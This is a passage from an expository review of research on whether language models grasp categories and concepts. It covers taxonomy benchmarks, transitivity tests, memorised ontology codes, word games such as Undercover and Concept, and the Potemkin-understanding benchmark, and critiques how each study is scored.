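In most of the taxonomies, accuracy fell from the general categories to the specific ones. GPT-4, for example, correctly placed the Sinitic languages in the Sino-Tibetan family but gave a wrong answer on whether the dialect Hailu is a type of Hakka Chinese. In biology, however, most models did little better than guessing at the middle levels, then improved suddenly at the last step, from species to genus. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the names, because a species' name includes its genus, as in *Verbascum chaixii*, a plant in the genus *Verbascum*. A model can use this shortcut without any knowledge of plants, but it is not repeating a memorised statement, because the shortcut also works for species it has never encountered.

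Later studies report much higher figures for biology. In *BioSpark* (2025), which describes a tool for finding design ideas in nature, GPT-4 wrote out the classification of each organism and got the family right 94.4% of the time, the order 96.7% and the genus 98.9%. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of organisms. A random species from a database of two million is likely to be obscure, whereas designers have more use for well-studied animals and plants.

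In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) created roughly 700,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which order the blue jay belongs to, with all four options from the same level of the taxonomy. They gave credit only for a complete path, meaning that the model placed an item correctly at every level. This standard is strict: a model that got each of five levels right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 59% of the paths (0.9⁵). The table shows the share of complete paths for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and for the language components of two small open models that also take images.

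| Taxonomy | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OV-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (four levels) | 99% | 64% | 33% |
| Animals from iNaturalist (six levels) | 97% | 52% | 12% |
| Animals from WordNet | 90% | 68% | 57% |
| Artifacts from WordNet | 42% | 35% | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models lack knowledge of taxonomy. That is too strong for Qwen, which got 52% of complete paths right, or about 88% of individual questions if its errors are independent. Probes trained on Qwen's hidden states for plant species also recovered nearly every path from the name alone, so the model seems to contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Shortening the plant taxonomy raised every open model's score, but none reached 90% at any depth.

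GPT-4o classified thousands of wild species almost perfectly but failed on artifacts such as household objects. The reference taxonomy may partly explain the difference. Biologists have agreed on named ranks, which the questions about species mention, but there are no agreed levels between a teapot and an artifact. When Qin and colleagues prepared their own questions from WordNet, they discarded 315 of 1,216 concepts, many because the categories above them were too abstract or odd. WordNet classifies a bubble as a kind of ball, for example. An answer that differs from WordNet's in such cases does not show that a model lacks a hierarchy.

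### Transitivity and direction

Consistency tests depend less on the reference taxonomy because they compare a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model classifies a sandal as a type of shoe and a shoe as a type of footwear. To be consistent, it must also classify a sandal as a type of footwear (transitivity) and must not classify a shoe as a type of sandal (asymmetry). A model that relied on surface association, which has no direction, would probably pass the transitivity check and fail the asymmetry check.

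In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two older models treated category relations as one-way and transitive, starting from 100 everyday things such as shoes, dogs and tables. All four models sometimes accepted a relation in both directions, more often for pairs like shoe and footwear than for pairs like sandal and shoe. The GPT models did best on transitivity, with GPT-3.5 slightly ahead of GPT-4. People who answered the underlying questions accepted 88% of WordNet's parent categories for the everyday things and 96% of its subtypes, so some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable disagreements.

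The same study tested whether properties pass from general categories to their subtypes. When GPT-4 accepted a property for a general category like footwear, it also accepted that property for a subtype like sandals 73% of the time. This rose to 85% when it had also accepted the property for the category in between, such as shoes. A model that passed properties down step by step would show this pattern, but so would a model with no hierarchy if it readily accepted some properties, such as "is manufactured", for almost anything.

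Tests of transitivity (if A is a B and B is a C, then A is a C) have a similar problem. A model may well have read "A sandal is a type of footwear", so it can give three consistent answers from three stored statements. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, found that BERT does not fully obey the rule. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), when BERT classified the first two pairs correctly, it also classified the third correctly in about 80% of cases. That is evidence of inference only if BERT did clearly worse on the third pair when it had got either of the first two wrong.

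*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes a test that reversed word pairs such as "animal" and "dog" and checked whether classifiers applied to the models' internal states reversed their predictions. The classifiers were more accurate in one direction than in the other, by 0.24 even for Llama. A classifier could get some of these pairs right by detecting that "animal" is a very general word, without comparing it with "dog". Using pairs in which the same word is sometimes the category and sometimes the member would rule this out. For example, "shoe" is a member of the category "footwear" and is itself the category for "sandal".

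The strangest result comes from Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, who tested models trained only to predict text. Instead of asking questions, they used the probabilities of single words: "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" (p₁), "mammal" after "Every dog is a" (p₂) and "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a" (p₃). Transitivity fails only if the first two statements hold and the third does not, so the probability that a model is consistent is:

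P(consistent) = 1 − p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃)

If each statement were a coin toss, this would be 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. A model passes an item if it exceeds that figure. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, passed 81% of the items, while the largest one tested, with 12 billion, passed 40%. Larger Llama and Qwen models also tended to do worse than smaller ones.

The formula helps explain why. A model that had learned nothing and gave all three statements a probability of 0.1 would score 0.99 and pass, because it gave the first two such low probabilities. A model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would score about 0.5 and fail. Its probability for "mammal" could be low even if it has learned that golden retrievers are mammals, because people usually continue "A golden retriever is a" with "dog", which leaves less probability for "mammal".

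Richardson and colleagues adjust the probabilities for the number of plausible continuations, but the preference for the more specific word remains. The preference grows with model size, though they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their result is better evidence about what larger models predict people will write than about whether those models have a taxonomy.

### Memorised codes

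Sun and colleagues chose taxonomies that differ in popularity, which they measured by counting search results for category names. They attribute the low scores in specialised domains to the scarcity of such material in training text. Earlier, Hanna and Mareček (2021) found in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* that BERT had limited knowledge of the parent categories of uncommon words. These findings are consistent with models memorising categories one statement at a time, but they do not establish it.

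To study memorisation on its own, researchers need facts that cannot be worked out from other knowledge. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) used the codes assigned to entries in ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts. In the Gene Ontology, the code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and the code for "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. Even a perfect understanding of kidneys would not let a model derive either code, so it can give the right one only if the code appeared in its training data.

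GPT-4 produced the exact code for 37% of the diseases in ICD-10, 13% of the entries in the Gene Ontology, and about 1% of those in Wikidata and in Uberon, a catalogue of anatomy. Pythia-12B, a much smaller model, got no Uberon codes right. Nearly all Uberon codes are missing from PubMed, a medical database that supplied part of Pythia's training text.

Bombieri and colleagues then used Google to estimate how many web pages contained each name together with its code. They sorted the entries into 50 groups by this count and compared the count with accuracy. For GPT-4 and the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean that accuracy rose with every step from the rarest group to the most common. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual codes, so the correlation is weaker at the level of single codes. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common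 groups, while GPT-3.5 got none right in a sample from the rarest group, even with repeated attempts.

They also propose a sign of memorisation that does not require counting web pages. They asked the same question in five languages, and at 11 settings of the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Entries with more stable answers were more often correct. Using stability as a sign of memorisation makes sense for codes, because a model that has not stored the number can only guess, and its guesses vary. It would not work for categories, because a model that classified robins by an abstraction would also call them birds in Italian and at every temperature.

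### Why rare categories are hard for any learner

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and attributes this to memorisation. The codes confirm that memorisation produces such an effect. But we can infer memorisation from a frequency effect only if other ways of learning would not also produce one.

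A learner's accuracy can rise with word frequency even if it memorises nothing. For example, a learner that stores no sentences could judge whether an unfamiliar animal is an ape or a monkey from descriptions that each point to the right answer 70% of the time. If it goes with the majority, it will be right 70% of the time after one description, 78% after three and 90% after nine. People also remember better what they have met more often, as Bombieri and colleagues point out, and nobody concludes from this that people have no concepts.

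Frequency may even help a model find general structure. For some relations, one linear formula turns a model's representation of any subject into that of the matching object, such as John Lennon into the Beatles. A formula that works for many subjects is closer to an abstraction than to a list of stored pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows that the performance of such formulas helps predict how often the subject and object occur together in training text, and that it adds information to the probability the model gives the right answer.

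A better test would count separately how often the text states that a species belongs to a category and how often it describes the species in other ways. If a model has only memorised associations, its accuracy should fall to guessing as the first count approaches zero, as it did with the codes. If it has an abstraction, it should still correctly classify a species that the text often describes but never explicitly classifies. Counting only how often a name appears, as Sun and colleagues did to rank their taxonomies, cannot distinguish these possibilities because well-known species are both classified and described more often.

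### The form of statements in training data

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) come closest to such a test in *LECAT*, although they studied features of categories, not membership. They used Pythia and OLMo 3, two model families whose training data researchers can examine, and 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow. For each pair, they sampled up to 4,000 passages and had another language model sort them by how they expressed the link. Some passages stated the link outright, some described a single example, and others gave an exception or a circumstance that strengthened or weakened it.

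They measured co-occurrence by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words share a document with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [P(category, feature) / (P(category) · P(feature))]

If "airplane" appears in 1% of documents and "fast" in 10%, both words should appear together in 0.1% by chance. If they appear together in 0.3%, the ratio is 3 and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive. Mun and colleagues found that higher PMI went with better learning only in the larger models, although one might expect small models to depend on such associations and larger ones to outgrow them.

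Mun and colleagues also tested whether models adjust a feature to its context. "Fast" should become more likely after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are", and less likely after "Airplanes with broken engines are". The smallest Pythia model passed the strong-engine comparison for 82% of the pairs, but the largest models passed only about half. They suspect that larger models have memorised bare statements such as "Airplanes are fast" more firmly. Competition between words could also contribute, as with "dog" and "mammal", because a reader may expect "expensive" or "heavy" after a mention of strong engines. Competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since their probability measure agreed well with ratings of the models' freely written answers (a correlation of 0.88).

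At every model size, models used the feature less flexibly for pairs that the training text often stated outright. This fits memorisation better than an effect of frequency alone, because it depends on the form of the statements as well as their number. But the pairs also differ in other ways. For example, writers state outright that skyscrapers are tall because it is part of the definition. Hardly any circumstance would make a skyscraper short, so a model would be right to ignore the context. To remove such differences, Mun and colleagues also trained a small model on text in which they controlled how often and in what form each link appeared.

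## The Undercover game as a test of distinguishing features

In a minimal pair or a yes-or-no question, researchers choose the feature and the model only has to judge whether it fits. A person who understands the difference between monkeys and apes can also come up with it unprompted, and will notice when somebody else's description fits one animal but not the other. The party game Undercover calls for both skills. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Probe by Gaming*, turned it into a test of language models named CK-Arena, short for Conceptual Knowledge Arena. They revised the paper in February 2026 and retitled it *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*

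### The case against fixed questions

Xu and colleagues complain that tests of isolated facts miss conceptual structure, which is one reason for using a game. Fixed question sets are also slow and expensive to write and update, whereas a game produces new material every time somebody plays it. Published questions may also end up in a model's training text, where it can memorise the answers. The game avoids this problem because a conversation among six players has no answer key.

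The criticism about testing isolated facts applies more to general knowledge tests than to COMPS, which already compares similar concepts. A game also requires the model to choose a feature for a purpose while taking account of what others have said, but it gives researchers less control. In COMPS, researchers could pick a difficult property and a misleading wrong answer, whereas a model playing a game can stick to the features it handles well, so a win doesn't show the limits of its knowledge.

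### One round with football and basketball

Six models play the game: four civilians, who all receive the same word, and two undercover agents, who receive a closely related one. Each player sees only its own word, so at first it cannot tell which side it is on. The players take turns describing their word in a sentence without naming it, then vote to eliminate a player. The civilians win if both undercover agents are eliminated. The undercover agents win if they survive until they equal the civilians in number.

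Suppose the civilians have "football" (soccer) and the undercover agents have "basketball", an example that Xu and colleagues use. A civilian opens with "two teams play it". This is true of both sports, so it doesn't reveal which word the player has. An undercover agent follows with "it needs a ball", which is also true of both. Another civilian then says "players mostly use their feet". The other three civilians can infer from this distinguishing feature that the speaker is probably on their side.

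The clue about feet also helps the undercover agents, whose word is "basketball". Basketball players do not mostly use their feet, so each agent can infer that its word is different and that the other word is probably "football". The agents then need to describe features that both sports share, such as having a referee. If an agent had opened with "players bounce it on the floor", the civilians could have identified it and voted it out.

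Mentioning a feature that both words share therefore protects undercover agents and players who don't yet know which side they are on. Mentioning a distinguishing feature helps civilians recognise one another, but doing so too early gives the word away. If every civilian mentions only shared features, players have no evidence to guide their votes. This happened in a game where the civilians had "surfboard" and the undercover agents had "paddleboard". Claude Opus 4.1, a civilian, described its word as "a piece of equipment that helps people glide across a surface". GPT-5, an undercover agent, mentioned a leash and the walk to the shoreline, which suit either board. The four civilians voted for four different players, both undercover agents voted for Claude, and Claude was eliminated.

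### Materials, judges and scores

Xu and colleagues wrote 529 pairs of English words: 220 of concrete nouns, 100 of abstract nouns, 109 of adverbs and 100 of verbs. They used only concrete nouns in the first version because these have the most features to describe. The revised version has 464 main games in twelve categories.

Other language models judge each description. In the first version, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave three scores between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2. A description scores lower on novelty if it repeats an earlier one, and lower on reasonableness if it does not fit the player's own word. "It gives me a headache" gets 0.2 for reasonableness as a description of a soccer ball, because the connection to heading the ball is far-fetched. Relevance measures how specifically a description points to the word, so "a spherical object" gets only 0.2 for relevance, although it is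 perfectly reasonable. The game automatically expels a player whose novelty or reasonableness is too low. When the two judges differed by at least 0.4, people reviewed the scores. In the revised version, people corrected 3.1% of them.

The revised version combines a player's results in one score:

score = 0.75 × win + 0.15 × survival + 0.10 × voting

A player's score depends mostly on whether its side wins. A player on the winning side gets at least 0.75, while a player on the losing side gets at most 0.25, even if it survives to the end and always votes for an undercover agent.

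This would be unfair to models that often draw the undercover word, because civilians win about two-thirds of games. CK-Arena therefore uses ratings like those of chess players, with a correction of 120 points for the civilian side. The expected score of a civilian with rating R_c against an undercover agent with rating R_u is:

E = 1 / [1 + 10^(−(R_c + 120 − R_u)/400)]

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is −120/400, or −0.3. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, E is about 1/1.5, or 0.67, which matches the civilians' observed win rate. A civilian that wins two-thirds of its games against equally rated opponents has therefore performed only as well as its rating predicts.

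The right correction depends on the players. If models became much better at concealment, the civilians' advantage would shrink and a 120-point correction would be too large.

### How the models did

The table shows results from the first version. The last two columns give the average relevance of each model's descriptions, meaning how specific they were.

| Model | Wins as civilian | Wins as undercover | Relevance as civilian | Relevance as undercover |
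|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 34% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 37% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 67% | 35% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 31% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Five of the six models were slightly vaguer as undercover agents than as civilians, as good play requires. But no single level of detail was best, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both won often with very different styles.

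The civilians won about twice as many games as they would have if a random player had left after every round, which shows that the descriptions carried information. Under random elimination, there are five orders in which both undercover agents leave in time, each with a probability of 1/15, so the civilians would win a third of games.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. The win rates imply about 144 games, in which DeepSeek-V3 won 16 of its 41 as an undercover agent and Claude 3.5 Haiku won 13 of its 51. Two equally good players would differ by that much about one time in six, and a gap that large is even more likely here because these two are the best and worst of six models. A player's result also depends heavily on its teammates.

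The scores for individual categories are based on even fewer games, an average of 13 per model in each of the 11 categories. DeepSeek-V3 won 80% of its games about animals, GPT-4o won 80% of its games about landforms, and Claude 3.5 Haiku won 14% of its games about people and social roles. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to gaps in the models' knowledge, but among 66 combinations of model and category, a few scores of 80% would occur by chance. The 14% is harder to explain by chance, but it could be a single win in seven games.

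The same problem affects a more surprising claim, that Qwen2.5-32B understands concepts better than the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues tested this by putting four copies of one model against two of the other. Based on their percentages, the smaller model won 16 games to 13 when it played the civilians, and each model won 15 when the larger model played them. These results provide no evidence that either model understands concepts better.

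### Knowledge and bluffing

To win at Undercover, a model has to recall features of its word, work out the other word, infer which side it is on, keep track of who said what, and decide how much to reveal. Only the first two depend mainly on concepts. *MAgIC* (2023), on which CK-Arena builds, uses the same game to test judgement and deception rather than concepts, and *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses a version with one undercover player among six to test how well models infer other players' intentions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) makes a similar criticism of another set of games, each of which is supposed to test one type of reasoning but draws on several.

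Winning can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. In one game, the civilians had "tiger" and the undercover agents had "lion". DeepSeek-V3, a civilian, described a solitary hunter, which distinguishes tigers from lions. The judges decided that its description was too close to earlier ones and expelled it, and the undercover side won.

In another game, a human player had "shark" and guessed correctly that the civilians had "whale". The player wrote "It lives in the sea but breathes through its lungs", which is true of whales but not of sharks. The judges expelled the player because descriptions must fit the player's own word. Xu and colleagues defend this rule as a way to reward understanding rather than deception, but the player had correctly identified the distinguishing feature and used it on purpose.

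A model can also lose despite knowing the words. In *LLMArena* (2024), a small model with the word "moon" had to find the player whose word was "sun". One player had described its word as big and hot, but the model suspected others, including one that had described its word as "a natural satellite". It had matched descriptions to the wrong players, much as older models confused the wug with the dax in COMPS. GPT-4 was the only model tested that could work out that it was the undercover player.

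CK-Arena includes a variant that removes much of this difficulty. All players learn both words and which side they are on, and they describe what the two things have in common. An audience model that knows neither word then votes for the player who fits in least. In 58 such games among Qwen models of different sizes, the undercover side won about 60%, close to the 67% it would win if the votes were random. The audience could hardly tell the sides apart, so the models could evidently describe shared features once they knew both words. These games used only food words, so they are not directly comparable with the main ones, but they suggest that much of the undercover agents' trouble lies in working out which side they are on and what the other word is.

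A newer word game measures informativeness and secrecy separately. In Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, a model sees a category, up to twelve words from it and a secret word, and writes a message of at most five words. An "ally", who knows the secret, must pick this message out from five decoys. A "chameleon", who does not, must guess the secret. Language models play both roles. If the ally gives the right message a probability p, the message's utility is:

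utility = (p − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

This is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. Leakage is the same calculation for the chameleon, with the number of words in place of 6. The table shows some of the averages, in percent.

| Who wrote the message | Utility | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 |
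| A synonym of the secret word | 76 | 71 |

Several models matched people in giving the ally a recognisable clue, but all of them gave away far more to the chameleon. Other players would quickly expose a model with these weaknesses in Undercover, even if it knew the words well. Utility is not a pure measure of concepts either, because a clue can succeed through association without naming a feature. For example, "rabbit" was a successful message for "hat" because of magicians' tricks.

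Better tactics can also raise a model's win rate. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models diagram how each opponent turns observations into decisions, then use the diagram to predict the opponent's next move. This improved play across a range of games. The method doesn't teach a model anything about the things that players describe in Undercover, so any improvement it produced there would come from strategy.

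Surface association could explain even the results from the parts of the game that do depend on the words. Words such as "coach" and "stadium" often occur with both football and basketball, so a model that produced words associated with both would usually name a shared feature. CK-Arena has no equivalent of the invented animals and distractors that rule out this explanation in COMPS.

### Questions made from the games

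The revised version of CK-Arena partly answers the objection about bluffing. Xu and colleagues used material from the games to create 5,733 questions that a model can answer without bluffing. Across models, accuracy on these questions correlated with win rate at 0.89 according to the paper's introduction, or 0.87 according to its results. If bluffing had decided most games, the correlation should have been weaker.

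However, the questions come from the same games, so they are not independent evidence. A false description that both judges accepted could become the basis of a question without human review, because people reviewed only the scores on which the judges disagreed. Some of the models also supplied the descriptions, and may find their own wording easier. Stronger models also tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests of quite different abilities can still rank a mixed group of models in nearly the same order.

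The high correlation also weakens the argument for playing the game. If fixed questions rank models almost as the games do, researchers could get a similar ranking with less effort by asking the questions. The games would still be useful for generating contrasts between similar concepts that nobody had thought to write down. Researchers could check whether those contrasts measure concepts by taking questions from games between one group of models, having people verify the answers, and testing a different group on them.

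### The board game Concept

A cooperative game avoids the problem of bluffing, because both players want the guesser to succeed. In the board game Concept, the clue-giver must mark icons on a board instead of speaking. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower. The main clue is "building", with "metal" attached. A second clue is "flag", with "blue", "white" and "red" attached. The guesser has to apply "metal" to the building and the colours to the flag, then find something that fits all the clues.

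Gevers and Daelemans took about 1,100 English rounds from an online gaming site and gave seven models the human players' clues as text. On the 818 rounds with a complete set of clues, people had found the answer 93% of the time, while the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found it 39% of the time. The other models scored between 31% and 39%.

About half of this gap arises because the models were limited to ten guesses, while people could continue for longer. Over all rounds, including incomplete ones, people succeeded 92% of the time, but they succeeded within ten guesses in only 63% of rounds. Llama succeeded in 35%, so the gap shrinks from 57 points to 28 if only successes within ten guesses are counted. More guesses might not have helped the models as much as they helped people, because the models tended to get stuck on a wrong idea.

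The clues also favoured people, because a clue-giver who saw a person guess wrong could add a clue to correct the mistake, but nobody adapted the clues to the models' mistakes. An answer had to match the target exactly, so a synonym counted as wrong. Most models could write only ten tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before its answer. The one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes used up its 1,000 tokens before answering. The models date from September 2024 to August 2025, and several are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

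The type of answer made a large difference too:

| First clue | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 98% | 59% |
| Food | 94% | 53% |
| Film or theatre | 94% | 40% |
| Saying or quotation | 86% | 23% |
| Music | 91% | 18% |

To guess a song title from icons, a player must recall the song and see how somebody might have broken up its name, which has little to do with categories and their features. Animals are a fairer test, and the gap there is 39 points. If the limit of ten guesses would have lowered people's scores on animals as much as it did overall, about 10 points would remain. It would probably have lowered them less, because animals are easier, so the part of the gap that might concern concepts is between about 10 and 39 points.

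Even that part mixes different failures. When Gevers and Daelemans revealed the clues step by step, as in the original game, the models did worse, with a top score of 32%. They often repeated a guess that the prompt had already listed as wrong. A model could fail to use feedback in this way even if it knew everything about every animal. Other errors are more relevant to hierarchy. In some rounds the first clue was "building" and a model guessed something that was not a building. A player who represented the answer as a kind of building would have ruled out that guess, whatever the other clues suggested. Gevers and Daelemans do not count how often each kind of error occurred, and that count would reveal more about the models' concepts than the overall success rate.

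## Defining a concept and failing to use it

A correct definition is weak evidence that a language model has a concept, because a model can memorise definitions from dictionaries and textbooks. Teachers still treat a good definition as a sign that a student understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) set out when that inference is sound and tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They call failures to do so "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

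### Why exams work for people

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort poems, while the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is only a fact. An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0):

f: X → {0, 1}

X is the set of all relevant pieces of text, including possible definitions and possible examples. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

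if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets everything in S right must have the correct concept. The set can be small because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Suppose people misunderstood "ape" in only two ways, either by counting every monkey as an ape or by leaving out gibbons. Asking whether a baboon is an ape would catch the first mistake, and asking whether a gibbon is an ape would catch the second. Anyone who answered both questions correctly would understand the word, so the examiner would not need to ask about gorillas.

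A model might answer both questions correctly and then deny that a gorilla is an ape. No person in the example makes that mistake, so the exam does not test for it. The model would have potemkin understanding, because its interpretation matches f* on the keystone set but differs elsewhere, and its wrong answer about the gorilla would be a potemkin.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can have. Exams made for people are valid for models when F_l = F_h, though it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. If this condition fails, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions from the same pool. But nobody could infer from the score that the model can do everything else that a person with that score can do.

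The potemkin framework sets a very strict standard for understanding a concept. The interpretation a person or model has of the concept, f, must match the correct interpretation, f*, on every text, so a poet who miscounted the syllables of one haiku would fail. People meet this standard only approximately, as they do the generality constraint, so how often models fail matters more than whether they ever fail.

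### The ABAB rhyme

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

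Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers, because someone who could state the rule and tell that the two words don't rhyme would pick another word. That is plausible, but it assumes that the person checks the word before answering. A model that writes its answer immediately does not make that check.

Choosing a word is also a different task from judging one, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains. A model judging an answer assesses only that answer, while a model producing one has to divide its probability among all the acceptable answers. In a made-up example, a model gives six words that rhyme with "out" a probability of 8% each, and gives "soft" 12%. The rhyming words total 48%, but "soft" is still the most probable single word. A model could therefore write "soft" without having two conflicting ideas of what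 a rhyme is.

### The benchmark of 32 concepts

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku, and nine come from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The other eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. The models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

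The models then had to use each concept in three tasks. In the classification task, they decided whether an example fitted the concept. Some of the examples were poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and the examples of biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the models wrote an example of the concept that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku.

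The potemkin rate is the error rate on concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (One version of the paper gives 0.44 for classification in its main table, but the figures for the seven models in that table average 0.55.)

These figures are not directly comparable because the researchers doubled only the classification error rate. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, and doubling makes its error rate equal 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the questions wrong, whereas a rate of 0.40 on another task means that 40% of the answers were wrong. The models made the fewest errors on classification, even though its published error rate is the highest.

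Critics object that doubling the error rate inflates the result. The doubled rate can reasonably be interpreted as the share of questions on which a model guessed, assuming it got half of its guesses right and worked out the other answers correctly. But the researchers describe it as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, and a reader who takes that literally will think the models made twice as many classification errors as they did.

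The table gives the share of wrong answers in each domain, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

If the models had only memorised definitions, they should have guessed on classification and got about 50% wrong. They did much better than that in every domain, so they could apply the concepts to new cases to some extent.

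Which task is harder also depends on the domain. The models usually wrote good examples of biases but were much less reliable at finding biases in other people's posts. In game theory, they classified examples fairly well but failed most of the generation tasks. A model that lacked these concepts should have struggled with both tasks, so much of the difference probably comes from the other skills each task required.

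Generating examples in game theory took search and arithmetic as well as an understanding of the concept. Models had to invent tables of payoffs that met numerical conditions, such as a three-by-three table with a set number of outcomes in which neither player could gain without the other losing. Some prompts were impossible to satisfy if read literally. They asked for a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice across both players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game any payoff available to one player is also available to the other, so numbers have to repeat. Even a model that understood symmetric games perfectly would have failed these prompts, though the problem affected only one of the nine concepts.

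The overall rate for editing also depends heavily on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the other 23 concepts.

### Whether people would do better

People can also recite definitions they can't apply, as many students do after cramming for an exam. If this is common, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and the models' failures are less unusual than the framework implies. The researchers did not give the benchmark to people, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models' rates.

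Such a comparison matters most for the Reddit posts. Three psychologists labelled each post for each bias, and the researchers used the majority view, presumably because experts can disagree. Someone who could perfectly define a bias such as naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own, would probably still disagree with the psychologists about some posts. Part of the models' 35% error rate on biases may therefore reflect how hard the posts are to judge.

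Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this worry in two ways. First, they give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. In one, a model had to add a sentence to a post to show its writer committing the sunk cost fallacy. The model had the writer refuse to waste any more time on an argument, which is the opposite of the fallacy. Each example is convincing, but the researchers selected them to make the point, so they do not show what share of the errors are of this kind.

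The researchers also tried a more demanding keystone set. To pass, a model had to define the concept and answer up to four classification questions correctly. They then simulated whether it would get ten further questions right. It did so 19% of the time when the keystone was only the definition and 40% of the time when it included four questions as well, an improvement they call modest.

Ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, however. If errors are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time will get all ten right in 20% of cases (0.85¹⁰), and one that is right 91% of the time will do so in 39%. The simulation results are therefore consistent with a model that is usually right but not fully reliable, even when the keystone is only a definition. They still support the researchers' practical point that a few correct answers do not guarantee that a model will get the next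 ten right.

### Failures that concern sound or spelling

Language models process tokens, not sounds or letters, so they may have trouble counting syllables or finding rhymes however much they have learned about poetry. This could explain the failure on the ABAB poem, the best-known example of a potemkin. Similarly, a person deaf from birth might explain rhyme correctly but still choose a word that does not rhyme.

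This objection does not fully explain even the ABAB example. GPT-4o correctly identified that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, so it had the information about sound it needed but did not use it when generating the word.

It also doesn't apply to most of the benchmark. Only four of the 32 concepts depend on sound: the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, the slant rhyme (a near-rhyme) and the anapest, a unit of three syllables with the stress on the last. Some of the extra conditions in the literary generation task, such as starting with a word of one syllable, also involved sound or spelling. But neither sound nor spelling helps to explain the errors on biases or game theory.

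In another example, GPT-4o correctly defined an uncle as the brother of a nephew's parent. It then read about a family of two brothers, one brother's wife, and the brothers' mother and sister. Asked whether this family contained an uncle and a nephew, it answered wrongly, although the only sons mentioned were the brothers themselves. This error is closer than an error about sound to the category inferences that matter for taxonomies, because the model had to apply a relation to new individuals.

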